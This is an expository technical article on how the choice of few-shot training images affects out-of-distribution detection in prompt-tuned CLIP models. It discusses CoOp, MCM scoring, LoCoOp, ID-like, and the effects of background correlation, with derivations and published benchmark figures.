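# How the choice of few-shot training images affects out-of-distribution detection in prompt-tuned vision-language models

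## How a few labelled images tune a detector of unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input belongs to any of the classes a model is supposed to recognise. An ordinary image classifier always outputs one of its listed classes, so a classifier of bird species will label a photograph of a tree as some bird. To guard against this, an OOD detector computes a score for each input, accepts high-scoring inputs as in-distribution (ID), meaning they belong to a listed class, and rejects the rest.

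Miyai, Yang and colleagues found in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) that most recent out-of-distribution detectors that combine images with language are built on CLIP, a model OpenAI published in 2021. CLIP works on a new list of classes without further training, but researchers often adapt it first with a few labelled images per class, typically one to sixteen. They call one labelled image per class a "shot".

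Suppose two teams tune the same copy of CLIP with the same method for the same thousand classes, and differ only in which sixteen photographs of each class they labelled. Will their detectors be equally good at rejecting unfamiliar images?

An image is "unfamiliar", or OOD, if it belongs to none of the classes the user named, even if the model was trained on similar images. Miyai and colleagues define OOD this way in their survey because CLIP's training data covered an enormous range of things. CLIP was surely trained on images of trees, for example, but a tree is OOD for a list of birds and ID for a list of plants.

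### Images and class names in one space

CLIP consists of two neural networks, one that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and one that turns text into a vector in the same space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained both networks on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. For each batch of N pairs, they computed the similarity of every image to every text, then adjusted both networks to make the N true pairs more similar and the N² − N false pairs less similar.

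The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles. To classify an image, a user writes a sentence such as "a photo of a dog" for each class, encodes all the sentences, and looks for the one whose vector lies closest to the image's. A softmax turns the similarities $s_1, \dots, s_K$ for the K classes into probabilities:

$$p(y=i \mid x) = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

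The temperature τ controls how strongly the softmax exaggerates differences in similarity. When τ is low, a small lead produces a probability close to 1. Radford and colleagues learned τ during training, starting from 0.07 and keeping it from falling below 0.01.

Small changes in the wording of the sentence can noticeably affect accuracy. Zhou, Yang and colleagues reported in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (2021) that adding the word "a" before the class name raised accuracy by more than 5% on Caltech101, a set of everyday object photographs. Because searching for good wording by hand is slow, they used a few labelled images to learn it instead.

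### Training the words around the class name

Their method, Context Optimization or CoOp, replaces the words around the class name with trainable vectors. The prompt for class i becomes

$$t_i = [V]_1 [V]_2 \dots [V]_N [\text{CLASS}_i]$$

where each $[V]$ has the size of a word embedding, 512 numbers in CLIP, and need not correspond to any real word. In the usual version all classes share the same N context vectors. With N = 16 that makes 8,192 trainable numbers, however long the class list. Everything else in CLIP stays frozen.

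In each training step, the program puts the current context vectors in front of every class name and encodes the resulting K prompts into K text vectors. It encodes a batch of labelled images and computes their similarities to those text vectors. It then applies the softmax with CLIP's own low temperature and computes the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Finally, it passes the gradient of that loss back through the frozen text encoder and updates only the context vectors. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, Zhou and colleagues made 50 passes through the labelled images.

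Because the classes share the context, a gradient from one photograph of a goldfish moves the text vectors of all 1,000 classes, including "toilet paper". The loss uses only ID images and depends only on how far the correct class scores above the other listed classes, so any change that tuning makes to the similarities between unfamiliar images and the text vectors is a side effect.

CoOp also has a version with separate context vectors for each class. On ImageNet, this multiplies the number of trainable parameters by a thousand, to about 8.2 million. Zhou and colleagues found that with fewer than eight shots, this version mostly does worse than shared context, which they attribute to the extra parameters needing more data. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) still tunes one set of vectors for all classes, and keeps a frozen copy of "a photo of a" beside it to preserve the untuned model's behaviour.

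With sixteen shots and the ViT-B/16 image encoder, CoOp raised accuracy on ImageNet from 66.7% to 71.9%. Accuracy measures how often the model assigns ID images to the correct class, not how it scores images that belong to none of the classes.

### From similarities to a verdict

The standard score comes from Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*. Maximum Concept Matching, or MCM, is the highest softmax value over the listed classes:

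$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

This score is the classifier's confidence in its top answer, except that it uses a different temperature. Ming and colleagues set τ to 1 for scoring, up to a hundred times the value used in training. They designed the score for zero-shot detection, which needs only the class names, but the same formula applies after prompt learning, with the tuned text vectors replacing those from handwritten prompts.

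At τ = 1 the formula has a simple reading. CLIP's similarities lie close together, and for small differences the softmax is almost linear, so the score comes to roughly

$$S_{\text{MCM}} \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + s_{\max} - \bar{s}\right)$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average similarity over all K classes. MCM is thus close to a measure of how far the best class stands out from the average one. An image that resembles every class equally gets 1/K, the lowest possible score.

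In a task with the classes heron, tractor and violin, a photograph of a heron might have similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.18 to the three classes, in that order. An OOD photograph of a rowing boat on a lake might have 0.22, 0.21 and 0.20. The heron's score is $e^{0.30}/(e^{0.30}+e^{0.20}+e^{0.18})$ = 1.350/3.768 = 0.358. The boat's score is 1.246/3.701 = 0.337, barely above the minimum of one third.

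Now suppose that tuning has moved the text vector for "heron" slightly towards water, and the boat's top similarity rises to 0.24.

| Image | Similarities | MCM, τ = 1 | Same formula, τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron (ID) | 0.30, 0.20, 0.18 | 0.3582 | 0.99995 |
| Boat (OOD) | 0.22, 0.21, 0.20 | 0.3367 | 0.665 |
| Boat, after the shift | 0.24, 0.21, 0.20 | 0.3412 | 0.936 |

At τ = 1, the gap between heron and boat shrinks by about a fifth, from 0.0215 to 0.0170. At τ = 0.01, the lowest temperature that CLIP's training allowed, the same shift shrinks the gap by four fifths, because the heron's score is already close to 1 and has almost no room to rise.

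Softmax scores can be as close together as 0.358 and 0.337, but Ming and colleagues found that they detected OOD images better than the top similarity alone. On ImageNet's thousand classes, 69.1% of OOD images passed the usual threshold with the raw top similarity, compared with 42.7% with MCM, which applies the softmax. Their explanation is that OOD images tend to have nearly equal similarities to all classes, so the top class's lead over the others carries information that the top value alone lacks. They also proved that softmax scaling cannot raise the error rate above that of the raw similarity once τ exceeds a certain bound, which they estimated at 0.65 for a 100-class task. That estimate is sensitive to a threshold they read off a plot. If the threshold were 0.0105 instead of 0.011, the bound would be about 1.25, so the measured difference is stronger evidence for the method.

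The user picks a threshold λ and accepts an image as ID if its score is at least λ. By convention, λ is set so that 95% of ID images pass. **FPR95**, the false positive rate at 95% acceptance, is the share of OOD images that also pass, so lower is better. The other common measure, **AUROC**, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation.

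The two measures can react differently to the same change. With a threshold of 0.34, the boat is correctly rejected before the shift and wrongly accepted after it, which raises FPR95. But the heron scores higher than the boat both times, so this pair's contribution to AUROC does not change. FPR95 also depends heavily on the lowest-scoring 5% of ID images, because they set the threshold. A tuned prompt can therefore worsen FPR95 without changing any OOD score, by lowering the scores of some difficult heron photographs.

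### Scoring regions as well as whole images

MCM uses one vector for the whole picture. If a heron occupies a corner and boats fill the rest, that vector mixes all of it, and the image may look OOD. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *GL-MCM*, therefore added a second term computed from CLIP's local features, the representations of separate regions of the image. CLIP normally forms a weighted sum of its regional vectors and then projects the result into the space it shares with text. Because the projection is linear, one can skip the sum and project each region separately. The local score is the best match of any region r to any class:

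$$S_{\text{L-MCM}}(x) = \max_{i,\,r} \frac{e^{s_{i,r}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{j,r}/\tau}}, \qquad S_{\text{GL-MCM}} = S_{\text{MCM}} + w\, S_{\text{L-MCM}}$$

Here $s_{i,r}$ is the similarity of region r to class i, τ is again 1, and w is the weight of the local term. Miyai and colleagues used w = 0.5 for ImageNet, where one object usually dominates the picture, and w = 1 for datasets of crowded scenes.

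ViT-B/16 divides an image into 14 × 14 = 196 patches. With a thousand classes, the local score is the maximum of 196,000 numbers, so a single patch that happens to resemble some class is enough to raise it. The local score performs badly on its own, with an FPR95 of 73.6% on ImageNet, but adding it to the global score lowers the zero-shot FPR95 from 42.7% to 35.3%.

### The standard test

Most work on few-shot detection with CLIP uses the same benchmark, with the thousand classes of ImageNet-1K as the ID classes. The OOD images come from four other collections: iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (both scenes), and Textures (surfaces and patterns), in subsets whose categories do not overlap with ImageNet's. Researchers tune on 1 to 16 shots and report FPR95 and AUROC for each collection and their averages. At 16 shots, the training set holds 16,000 images, about one in eighty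 of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images.

The size of the class list makes the test hard. Ming and colleagues measured a zero-shot FPR95 of 0.08% with a list of car models as ID and the same four collections as OOD. It was 32.6% with a hundred ImageNet classes as ID and 42.7% with all thousand. But the test may be too easy in another respect. Miyai and colleagues note in their survey that the OOD collections are far from ImageNet in meaning, and that newer benchmarks require finer distinctions by splitting ImageNet's own classes into ID and OOD halves. Results on the standard test may not carry over to such distinctions, such as telling a dog from a wolf.

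The GL-MCM experiments show how much training with sixteen shots helps on this benchmark. They include LoCoOp (Miyai, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a variant of CoOp that adds an OOD regularisation loss. This loss uses background regions of the training images as stand-ins for OOD data.

| Model and score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
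| Zero-shot, MCM | 30.9 | 37.6 | 44.7 | 57.8 | 42.7 | 90.8 |
| Zero-shot, GL-MCM | 17.4 | 30.8 | 37.6 | 55.2 | 35.3 | 91.5 |
| CoOp, MCM | 28.0 | 37.0 | 43.0 | 39.3 | 36.8 | 91.9 |
| CoOp, GL-MCM | 16.9 | 28.3 | 36.1 | 38.9 | 30.0 | 92.6 |
| LoCoOp, MCM | 23.1 | 32.7 | 39.9 | 40.2 | 34.0 | 92.7 |
| LoCoOp, GL-MCM | 16.8 | 24.7 | 33.6 | 39.6 | 28.7 | 93.6 |

*FPR95 in per cent for each OOD collection; CoOp and LoCoOp with sixteen shots.*

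Tuning with CoOp lowers the average FPR95 under MCM by about six points, but almost four fifths of that reduction comes from Textures. On the other three collections, FPR95 improves by 0.6 to 2.9 points, while AUROC worsens by 0.03 to 0.28 points. A different set of training images might reverse changes this small, and we cannot rule that out from the averages in the table.

The labelled images can also be used without prompt learning. *GP-Adapter* (2026) stores them in a small cache and computes an uncertainty estimate from it without any training. In experiments on ImageNet and several OOD benchmarks, adding GP-Adapter to prompt-learning methods consistently improved their OOD detection.

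### The draw and the seed

The two teams differ in their draw, the particular set of labelled images that each trained on. Published experiments rarely vary the draw alone. They vary the random seed, the number that starts a program's random number generator. In the code that CoOp and many of its successors share, the seed determines which images the program picks for each class, the starting values of the context vectors, and the order of the training batches. CoOp takes those starting values from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.02.

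One can write the result of a single run, say its FPR95, as

$$\text{result} = \text{average} + \text{draw} + \text{other randomness} + \text{interaction}$$

where the interaction covers cases in which a particular draw does badly only from particular starting values. Repeating the training with new seeds changes all three terms after the average. The spread of the results, meaning their standard deviation, then mixes the effect of the images with everything else. To isolate the draw, an experimenter has to keep the starting vectors and the batch order fixed while exchanging the images, or else train every draw with several seeds and compare the variation between draws with the variation within them.

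*A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2023) treats data choice, data order and initialisation as distinct factors, but notes that they can interact and that the choice of data directly affects the order. Strictly speaking, two teams with different photographs cannot show them to the model in the same order, and can at most keep the order of the classes the same.

Studies of language models suggest that data order and initialisation also have effects too large to ignore. *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2024) measured the effect of each factor separately. For in-context learning, where a model receives labelled examples in its input without training, the choice of examples mattered most, though it mattered less as the number of examples grew. For fine-tuning on two-class tasks, data order and initialisation both had an appreciable effect. CoOp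 resembles fine-tuning in that it starts from random vectors and follows gradients batch by batch. The balance between these factors may differ for CLIP, because CoOp trains far fewer parameters than fine-tuning a language model usually does.

Zhou and colleagues compared initialising the prompt with random vectors and with the embeddings of "a photo of a", and both gave an average accuracy of 72.65% over eleven datasets. This is reassuring, but individual runs could still have differed, and the comparison measured accuracy without any OOD images.

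Researchers usually average results over three runs. Zhou and colleagues did so for CoOp, and the published scores for *LoCoOp* are averages over seeds 1, 2 and 3. Averaging makes comparisons between methods more stable, but a team that has labelled only one set of images may get a detector that scores well above or below the published average.

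## Why the choice of training images can change detection

CoOp leaves both of CLIP's encoders frozen, so both teams' detectors produce the same image vector for a photograph of a rowing boat. Only the class text vectors can differ. Each team's training photographs affect those vectors through the classification loss and, in LoCoOp and related methods, through a second loss computed on parts of the same photographs.

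The steps in this explanation are not equally well supported. How the loss moves a text vector follows from calculus. Miyai and colleagues argue in *LoCoOp* that this movement brings in backgrounds, which then hurt detection. Estimates of how quickly the effect should shrink with more images or more classes are derived from simple assumptions, not taken from published results, and could be wrong where those assumptions fail.

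### How one photograph moves a text vector

Write $z$ for the image vector, $g_i$ for the text vector of class i and y for the correct class, with all vectors scaled to length 1 so that the similarity $s_i$ is $z \cdot g_i$. The cross-entropy loss for one image is $L = -\log p_y$, and its derivative with respect to a text vector is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial g_i} = \frac{1}{\tau}\left(p_i - \mathbb{1}[i=y]\right) z$$

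where the indicator $\mathbb{1}[i=y]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Training steps against the gradient. A step of size η therefore adds $\frac{\eta}{\tau}(1-p_y)\,z$ to the correct class's text vector and subtracts $\frac{\eta}{\tau}\,p_i\,z$ from each of the others. A photograph labelled "heron" pulls the heron vector towards z and pushes "tractor" and "violin" away from it. Nothing in the formula singles out the bird: z is the vector of the whole image, including the water and the reeds.

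The formula treats the text vectors as if training updated them directly. CoOp trains only the context vectors, so a text vector can move toward z only as far as a change of context allows. Scaling to length 1 also removes the part of the step along $g_i$.

The pull is useful for classification. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning for V-L Models Through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) treat the tuned text vectors as classifier weights. Across eleven datasets, they found that methods were more accurate when their text vectors lay closer to the image vectors of their own class and were more evenly spread apart. They did not relate this closeness to the scores of OOD images.

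The factor $1-p_y$ makes some photographs pull much harder than others. At a temperature of 0.01, the clear heron photograph from the earlier example has $p_y$ = 0.99995 and hardly pulls at all. A heron half hidden in fog, with similarities of 0.24, 0.21 and 0.20, has $p_y$ = 0.936 and pulls more than a thousand times harder. If fourteen of a class's sixteen photographs have a factor of 0.02 and two have a factor of 0.8, their weighted average is about as noisy as a plain average of fewer than three photographs. The factors change as the hard photographs become easier during training, but early on the two hard ones could matter more than the other fourteen together.

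Backgrounds that all classes share should mostly cancel. Over the whole training set, $g_i$ moves in proportion to the sum of $(\mathbb{1}[y=i] - p_i)\,z$. In this sum, any part of $z$ that is the same in every image is multiplied by the difference between the actual and predicted numbers of photographs of class $i$, so it cancels once those numbers agree. Background that distinguishes one class's photographs from the rest, such as water that appears behind the herons and hardly anywhere else, remains. With few photographs, such a pattern can occur by chance.

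### Splitting the image into object and background

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, showed how to trace an image vector back to parts of the image. In a vision transformer such as ViT-B/16, each layer adds its output to a running total, and the output of each attention layer is a weighted sum over the image's patches. One can therefore add up everything that patch r contributes directly through the attention layers and call it $c_r$. Grouping the patches that cover the heron into o, and the others into b, gives

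$$z \approx \underbrace{\sum_{r \,\in\, \text{object}} c_r}_{o} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{r \,\in\, \text{background}} c_r}_{b}$$

up to a rescaling and some terms that belong to no patch. Most of those leftover terms vary little in ways that matter for classification. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct contributions of all the non-attention layers with their averages, a ViT-B/16 model's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 70.2% to 67.0%. *TraceCLIP* (2026) uses similar patch-by-patch terms as local features and compares them directly with text vectors.

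The split is less clean in practice. Gandelsman and colleagues count only direct contributions and ignore how one layer's output affects later layers. By the last layers, a patch that covers the heron's back may carry information about the lake around it, so o can also contain some information about the water.

Their experiments show that background information reaches the image vector and affects decisions. In Waterbirds, a dataset where bird type correlates with a land or water background, they removed the attention heads that respond to the background. This raised accuracy on the lowest-scoring combination of bird and background from 48% to 73%.

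Putting the split into the gradient step gives the effect of one heron photograph on an OOD image with vector x:

$$\Delta s_{\text{heron}}(x) = \frac{\eta}{\tau}\,(1-p_y)\,(o \cdot x + b \cdot x)$$

For a boat on a lake, $b \cdot x$ is probably the larger term. Miyai and colleagues propose this mechanism, in which CoOp brings a class's text vector closer to the backgrounds and unrelated objects in its training images, so that OOD images with similar contents score too high.

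Herons in the test set also stand in water, so their scores rise along with the boat's. Detection therefore gets worse only if the scores of OOD images rise more than those of the ID images that set the threshold, and the gradient alone does not determine whether they do. LoCoOp's extra loss, which is meant to remove background information, provides some evidence. At sixteen shots, it improved detection but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 72.1% to 71.7%. *LoCoOp* attributes the drop in accuracy to cases where the background helps classification, such as grass helping the model to recognise a dog. The drop of 0.4 points is small and consistent with this explanation, but it could have other causes.

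### How the error should shrink with more shots

Let k be the number of shots. The background part of one heron photograph is then the average background of all heron photographs, $\beta$, plus a deviation $\varepsilon$ particular to that photograph. If the k photographs are independent draws and the deviations have standard deviation σ, the mean background is

$$\bar b = \beta + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\varepsilon_j, \qquad \text{with an error of size } \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{k}}$$

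Going from 1 to 16 shots should thus cut the error by a factor of four, and going from 4 to 16 should halve it. The average β does not shrink with more shots. Herons stand in water, so a team with a thousand heron photographs would still pull its text vector towards water. More images should make the two teams' detectors more similar, but would not necessarily remove the influence of backgrounds on either one.

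The spread of FPR95 over repeated runs would fall fourfold along with the error only if the scores responded to the error in proportion, the photographs had about equal influence, and the draw of photographs were the only thing that varied. Suppose the draw contributes a standard deviation of 2 points at one shot, while the starting vectors and batch order contribute 1 point at every number of shots. When the draw's contribution falls fourfold to 0.5 points, the total falls only by half, from 2.24 to 1.12. Repeated training at several shot counts can test the prediction, provided the analysis allows for the variation that more shots do not remove.

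Noise in the pull should hurt the average result as well, and one-shot training does look harmful on some images. In the experiments of *LoCoOp*, CoOp with one shot had an FPR95 of 43.4% on iNaturalist under MCM, against 30.9% without any tuning. Averaged over the four OOD collections, FPR95 fell steadily as the number of shots grew:

| Shots | CoOp, MCM | LoCoOp, MCM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8 | 40.2 |
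| 2 | 41.9 | 38.9 |
| 4 | 40.4 | 37.0 |
| 8 | 38.5 | 36.0 |
| 16 | 36.8 | 34.0 |

*Average FPR95 in per cent. The zero-shot figure in the same experiments is 42.8.*

These are averages of three runs, so they are consistent with a noisy pull but do not show how much the results would differ between two draws of the same size.

A published analysis that comes close to this derivation concerns classification. Zeng (2026), in *DEFTS*, proposes a way to classify images with CLIP from a few examples and no training, and compares the mean vector of a class's k images with the text vector for that class. For independent draws, the expected squared distance between them, per dimension, is

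$$D^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

where $D^2$ measures how far the true class mean lies from the text vector, and $\sigma^2$ now measures how much the vectors of single images scatter around that mean. The derivation also assumes that the true means do not lie off to one side of the text vectors on average. Zeng grants that this is doubtful for CLIP, and keeps the assumption because a few images are too little to estimate the offset.

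Zeng estimated $\sigma^2$ on twelve datasets at 2% to 16% of the total squared distance, with ImageNet the highest. The draw of training images contributes only $\sigma^2/k$, where $k$ is the number of images per class. On ImageNet, this is about a seventh of the squared distance with one image per class and about a hundredth with sixteen.

Much of $D^2$ may have no effect on scores. Image vectors and text vectors occupy different regions of CLIP's space, and an offset common to all classes changes every similarity by the same amount, which the softmax cancels. The draw therefore probably accounts for a larger share of the differences that do affect scores than Zeng's percentages suggest. Zeng's accuracy figures are consistent with this. Assigning each test image to the class with the nearest mean image vector gave an average accuracy of 50.9% with one image per class and 81.8% with sixteen.

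Zeng's experiments support the $\sigma^2/k$ form for the error in a class mean. They include no prompt learning or OOD images, so they don't show how much of that error remains after the text encoder or how it affects FPR95.

### Why a thousand classes dilute the draw

Because CoOp's classes share their context vectors, the gradient on the context sums contributions from all K classes. If each class's photographs contribute an independent error, and the text encoder responds to a change of context in a similar way for every class, the error in the average gradient falls as $1/\sqrt{Kk}$, where $Kk$ is the total number of photographs. At equal shots, the random choice of photographs should therefore affect a context shared by 1,000 classes a tenth as much as one shared by ten. Even one-shot training on ImageNet averages over 1,000 photographs, compared with 160 for sixteen-shot training on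 ten classes.

With a thousand classes, the shared context has too few parameters to follow the accidental background of every class. In ViT-B/16, each text vector has 512 numbers, so a thousand classes have 512,000, while the context has only 8,192. Ten classes have only 5,120, so tuning could in principle move each text vector almost independently. The version of CoOp with separate context vectors for each class loses the averaging across classes altogether, because the goldfish context then depends mainly on the goldfish photographs.

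Two things could limit the benefit of this averaging. First, the errors may not be independent. If a team takes all its photographs indoors, every class shares that bias, and adding classes does not average it away. Second, the score depends on the best-matching class, not the average one. If one text vector out of a thousand drifts towards water, that may be enough for the detector to accept lake scenes as in-distribution, and a longer class list makes such a drift more likely. The factor of ten therefore applies to the error in the shared context and not directly to FPR95.

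### LoCoOp takes its stand-in OOD data from the same photographs

LoCoOp tries to undo the pull towards backgrounds by training on them as if they were OOD. It needs no segmentation labels. For each of the 196 regions of a training image, the program computes a probability for every class from the region's local feature, ranks the classes, and checks the rank of the correct one. A region counts as background if the correct class ranks below 200th:

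$$J = \{\, r : \operatorname{rank}\left(p_r(y)\right) > 200 \,\}$$

Miyai and colleagues set the cut-off K to 200 for ImageNet's thousand classes. They reasoned that the correct class should rank in the top 200 for a piece of the object, even when several similar classes rank higher. The program recomputes the set J as the context vectors change during training.

The regions in J are the surrogate OOD features, and the OOD regularisation loss is the negative entropy of their class probabilities:

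$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OOD}} = -H(p_r) = \sum_{i} p_r(i)\log p_r(i), \quad r \in J$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CoOp}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{OOD}}, \quad \lambda = 0.25$$

Entropy is highest when all classes are equally probable, which is also when MCM gives its lowest score. Differentiating the loss as before shows that it changes a text vector in proportion to $-p_r(i)\,(\log p_r(i) + H)$ times the region's feature. This moves the text vectors of the classes that the region resembles most away from its feature, and those of the classes it resembles least slightly toward it.

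This makes detection depend on the choice of training images in a second way, because the images now supply the negative examples as well as the positive ones. Sixteen shots on ImageNet provide about 3.1 million regions, and even one shot provides 196,000, but regions from one image share the same setting and lighting, so the number of independent backgrounds is closer to the number of images.

The rule can also miss background regions that need correcting. If the heron vector has drifted so far towards water that "heron" ranks among the top 200 classes for regions of plain water, those regions drop out of J for heron photographs, and the loss no longer corrects them there. The correction then has to come from photographs of other classes that show water, such as a photograph of an otter in which "otter" ranks low and "heron" ranks high for the water regions. Whether the training set contains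 enough of these depends on which images are drawn.

Mistakes in the other direction put pieces of objects into J. In a sharp close-up of a heron, the model will rank "heron" near the top for patches on the neck and wings. If the bird is distant, blurred or half behind reeds, the same patches may look more like driftwood or fence posts, and "heron" can fall to 250th. The program then trains the model to find no class in them. This mainly harms the classes the patches do resemble, since the probability of "heron" in those patches is already tiny. If these classes include the crane, the loss pushes the crane vector away from the appearance of long-legged birds. Real crane photographs then score lower, and the threshold has to drop to keep accepting 95% of ID images.

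The rule can misclassify parts of a cluttered photograph even when the model recognises everything in it, because it checks only the rank of the labelled class. If a photograph labelled "park bench" also shows a golden retriever, "park bench" may well rank below 200th on the dog's fur. The rule then treats the fur as background, even though golden retriever is an ImageNet class.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) published examples of such errors in *Self-Calibrated Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They used a CLIP model tuned by CoOp on sixteen shots to extract background regions from ImageNet photographs, and large parts of those regions lay on the labelled objects. The errors were worse when the model gave the correct class a lower probability. *LoCoOp* also contains pictures of extracted regions, in which the objects and background look accurately separated.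 These illustrations show that both outcomes occur, but not how often.

When Miyai and colleagues set the cut-off to 0, every region counted as OOD, including all the objects, and detection got worse in every setting they tried. Performance stayed high at cut-offs from 200 upwards, and even at 980, with only about one region left per image, LoCoOp clearly beat CoOp. The method evidently works with very different numbers of regions, which is mildly reassuring about occasional errors, though changing the cut-off for all images is not the same as changing the images.

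### ID-like builds outliers from random crops

In *ID-like Prompt Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bai, Han and colleagues (2023) also make OOD data from the training images, but they do it by cropping the images themselves. They take 256 random crops of each photograph and measure how similar each crop is to a handwritten description such as "a photo of a dog". The 32 most similar crops become ID examples and the 32 least similar become outliers. Because the crops come from around real ID objects, the outliers tend to resemble ID images. Bai and colleagues want this resemblance because they aim to detect OOD images that look like ID ones, such as a wolf when the ID classes include dogs.

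The method then learns one prompt for each class and a hundred OOD prompts with no class name in them. One loss term teaches the prompts to classify the ID crops. A second makes the outlier crops match the OOD prompts better than the class prompts, and a third keeps the OOD prompts from becoming copies of one another. The score of a test image is the share of its total match that goes to the class prompts:

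$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i/\tau} + \sum_{c=1}^{100} e^{s_c^{\text{OOD}}/\tau}}$$

With one shot per class on ImageNet, all 32,000 outliers come from 1,000 photographs. Here the choice of training images affects both the class prompts and the OOD prompts and, through the OOD prompts, the denominator of the score.

ID-like's random cropping and LoCoOp's rule fail on different photographs. LoCoOp can find no background in an image and leave J empty, whereas ID-like always takes the bottom 32 crops. If a dog's face fills the frame, those 32 crops still show dog, and training teaches the model to treat them as outliers. If the dog is small in a beach photograph, some of the top 32 crops may show only sand and still carry the label "dog". ID-like selects crops using CLIP with fixed descriptions, so errors made early in training cannot affect later selections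 as they can in LoCoOp. Yu and colleagues count ID-like among the methods that suffer from spurious OOD features, but they did not measure the contrast between close-ups and distant shots, which follows from the cropping rule.

### How far the cited theory reaches

*LoCoOp* states that earlier research "theoretically" guarantees the benefit of separating foreground from background, and cites two papers. One of them, *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019), concerns generative models, which estimate how probable an input is. It found that background statistics can dominate this estimate. On bacterial DNA, the estimated likelihood barely separated familiar from unfamiliar bacteria (AUROC 62.6%) because it depended heavily on the proportion of the bases G and C.

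Their remedy assumes that an input consists of a background part $x_B$ and a meaningful part $x_S$ that arise independently, so that $p(x) = p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$. They train a second model on randomly corrupted inputs, which should retain only the background statistics, and divide the first model's probability by the second's. If both models capture the background equally well, $p(x_B)$ cancels. The textbook chapter *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that this does not fully solve the problem, since the background statistics must first be found and modeled. The remedy has a more basic problem in prompt learning, because CoOp does not estimate the probability of an image, and the worry about herons is that bird and background do not occur independently.

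The other paper is closer to the matter. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, model a two-class problem in which each input has features essential to the class and environmental features that merely correlate with it. Both follow normal distributions. They prove that a classifier can rely on a combination of environmental features, even one that works equally well in every training environment, and that OOD detection can then fail. For an OOD input with no essential features and equally common classes, the classifier's confidence is

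$$p(y=1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2\beta\, u \cdot z_e}}$$

where $z_e$ holds the environmental features, u is the direction the classifier uses, and β is now the strength of the correlation along it. Any confidence below 100% is therefore attainable. With β = 1, the classifier is 99% confident once $u \cdot z_e$ reaches 2.3, and with β = 2 it needs only half as much. A classifier that used essential features alone would give such inputs a confidence of 50%.

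The theorem proves only that such inputs exist, and does not show that they are common. It describes the best classifier for a known distribution, so it does not account for sampling error or for differences between two draws of training images. It also does not show that LoCoOp's loss produces a classifier that uses only the foreground, which would be necessary to call the result a "guarantee".

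In the accompanying experiments, Ming, Yin and Li varied the training images. They trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on versions of Waterbirds in which a share r of waterbirds appeared on water and the same share of landbirds appeared on land. They repeated each setting four times.

| OOD images | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and water scenes | 59.9 ± 12.4 | 74.2 ± 13.1 | 74.4 ± 12.5 |
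| iSUN (scenes) | 19.7 ± 10.7 | 43.2 ± 12.5 | 57.4 ± 15.5 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 22.6 ± 12.1 | 43.3 ± 16.7 | 52.7 ± 13.7 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 15.3 ± 5.1 | 25.5 ± 8.1 | 43.9 ± 23.8 |

*FPR95 in per cent, mean and standard deviation over four runs.*

The increase from r = 0.5 to r = 0.9 is large compared with the variation between runs for iSUN and LSUN. It is less certain for the land and water scenes, where the four runs have a standard deviation of 12 points and the mean therefore has a standard error of about six. The direction of the errors supports the proposed mechanism, since the classifier classified an average of 93.9% of the OOD images with a water background as waterbirds.

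When the training set is small, r can change by chance. If half of all waterbird photographs show water, four random ones will all show it one time in sixteen, and r for that class will then be 1 in the training set. At sixteen shots, a true share of 0.7 will typically give a sample share between about 0.6 and 0.8. Chance differences in background are therefore a plausible cause of differences in detection. But Ming, Yin and Li set r deliberately, for both classes at once, and trained a full image classifier, so their figures cannot be applied to prompts tuned on two random sets of sixteen photographs.

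## Experiments that train on hard or mislabelled images on purpose

Ming, Yin and Li deliberately changed the backgrounds in a training set and OOD detection got worse, but they trained a full image classifier rather than tuning a prompt. Yu and colleagues ran the closest test for a tuned prompt. They trained LoCoOp, which treats background regions of the training photographs as OOD data, once on images that were easy for an earlier model and once on images that were hard for it.

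Yu and colleagues used CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder and ImageNet's thousand classes. They first tuned a LoCoOp model on four images per class, then ran it on a separate pool of 64 images per class and recorded the probability it gave to each image's labelled class. They counted a low probability as high uncertainty. They then trained one new LoCoOp model on the most certain images from every class and another on the least certain. The model trained on the uncertain images had the higher FPR95. They call the effect significant but show it only in a chart, and their text doesn't give the size of the difference or the number of images per class in the two training sets.

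They explain the result through the surrogate OOD features, which include more of the labelled object when the model is uncertain about an image. Training on such images should therefore teach the model to reject parts of real objects. They list as a limitation that detection "can be susceptible to the quality of limited ID training data", even with their own improved method. They suggest that others look for ways to select suitable training images, or to make the methods less sensitive to which images are used.

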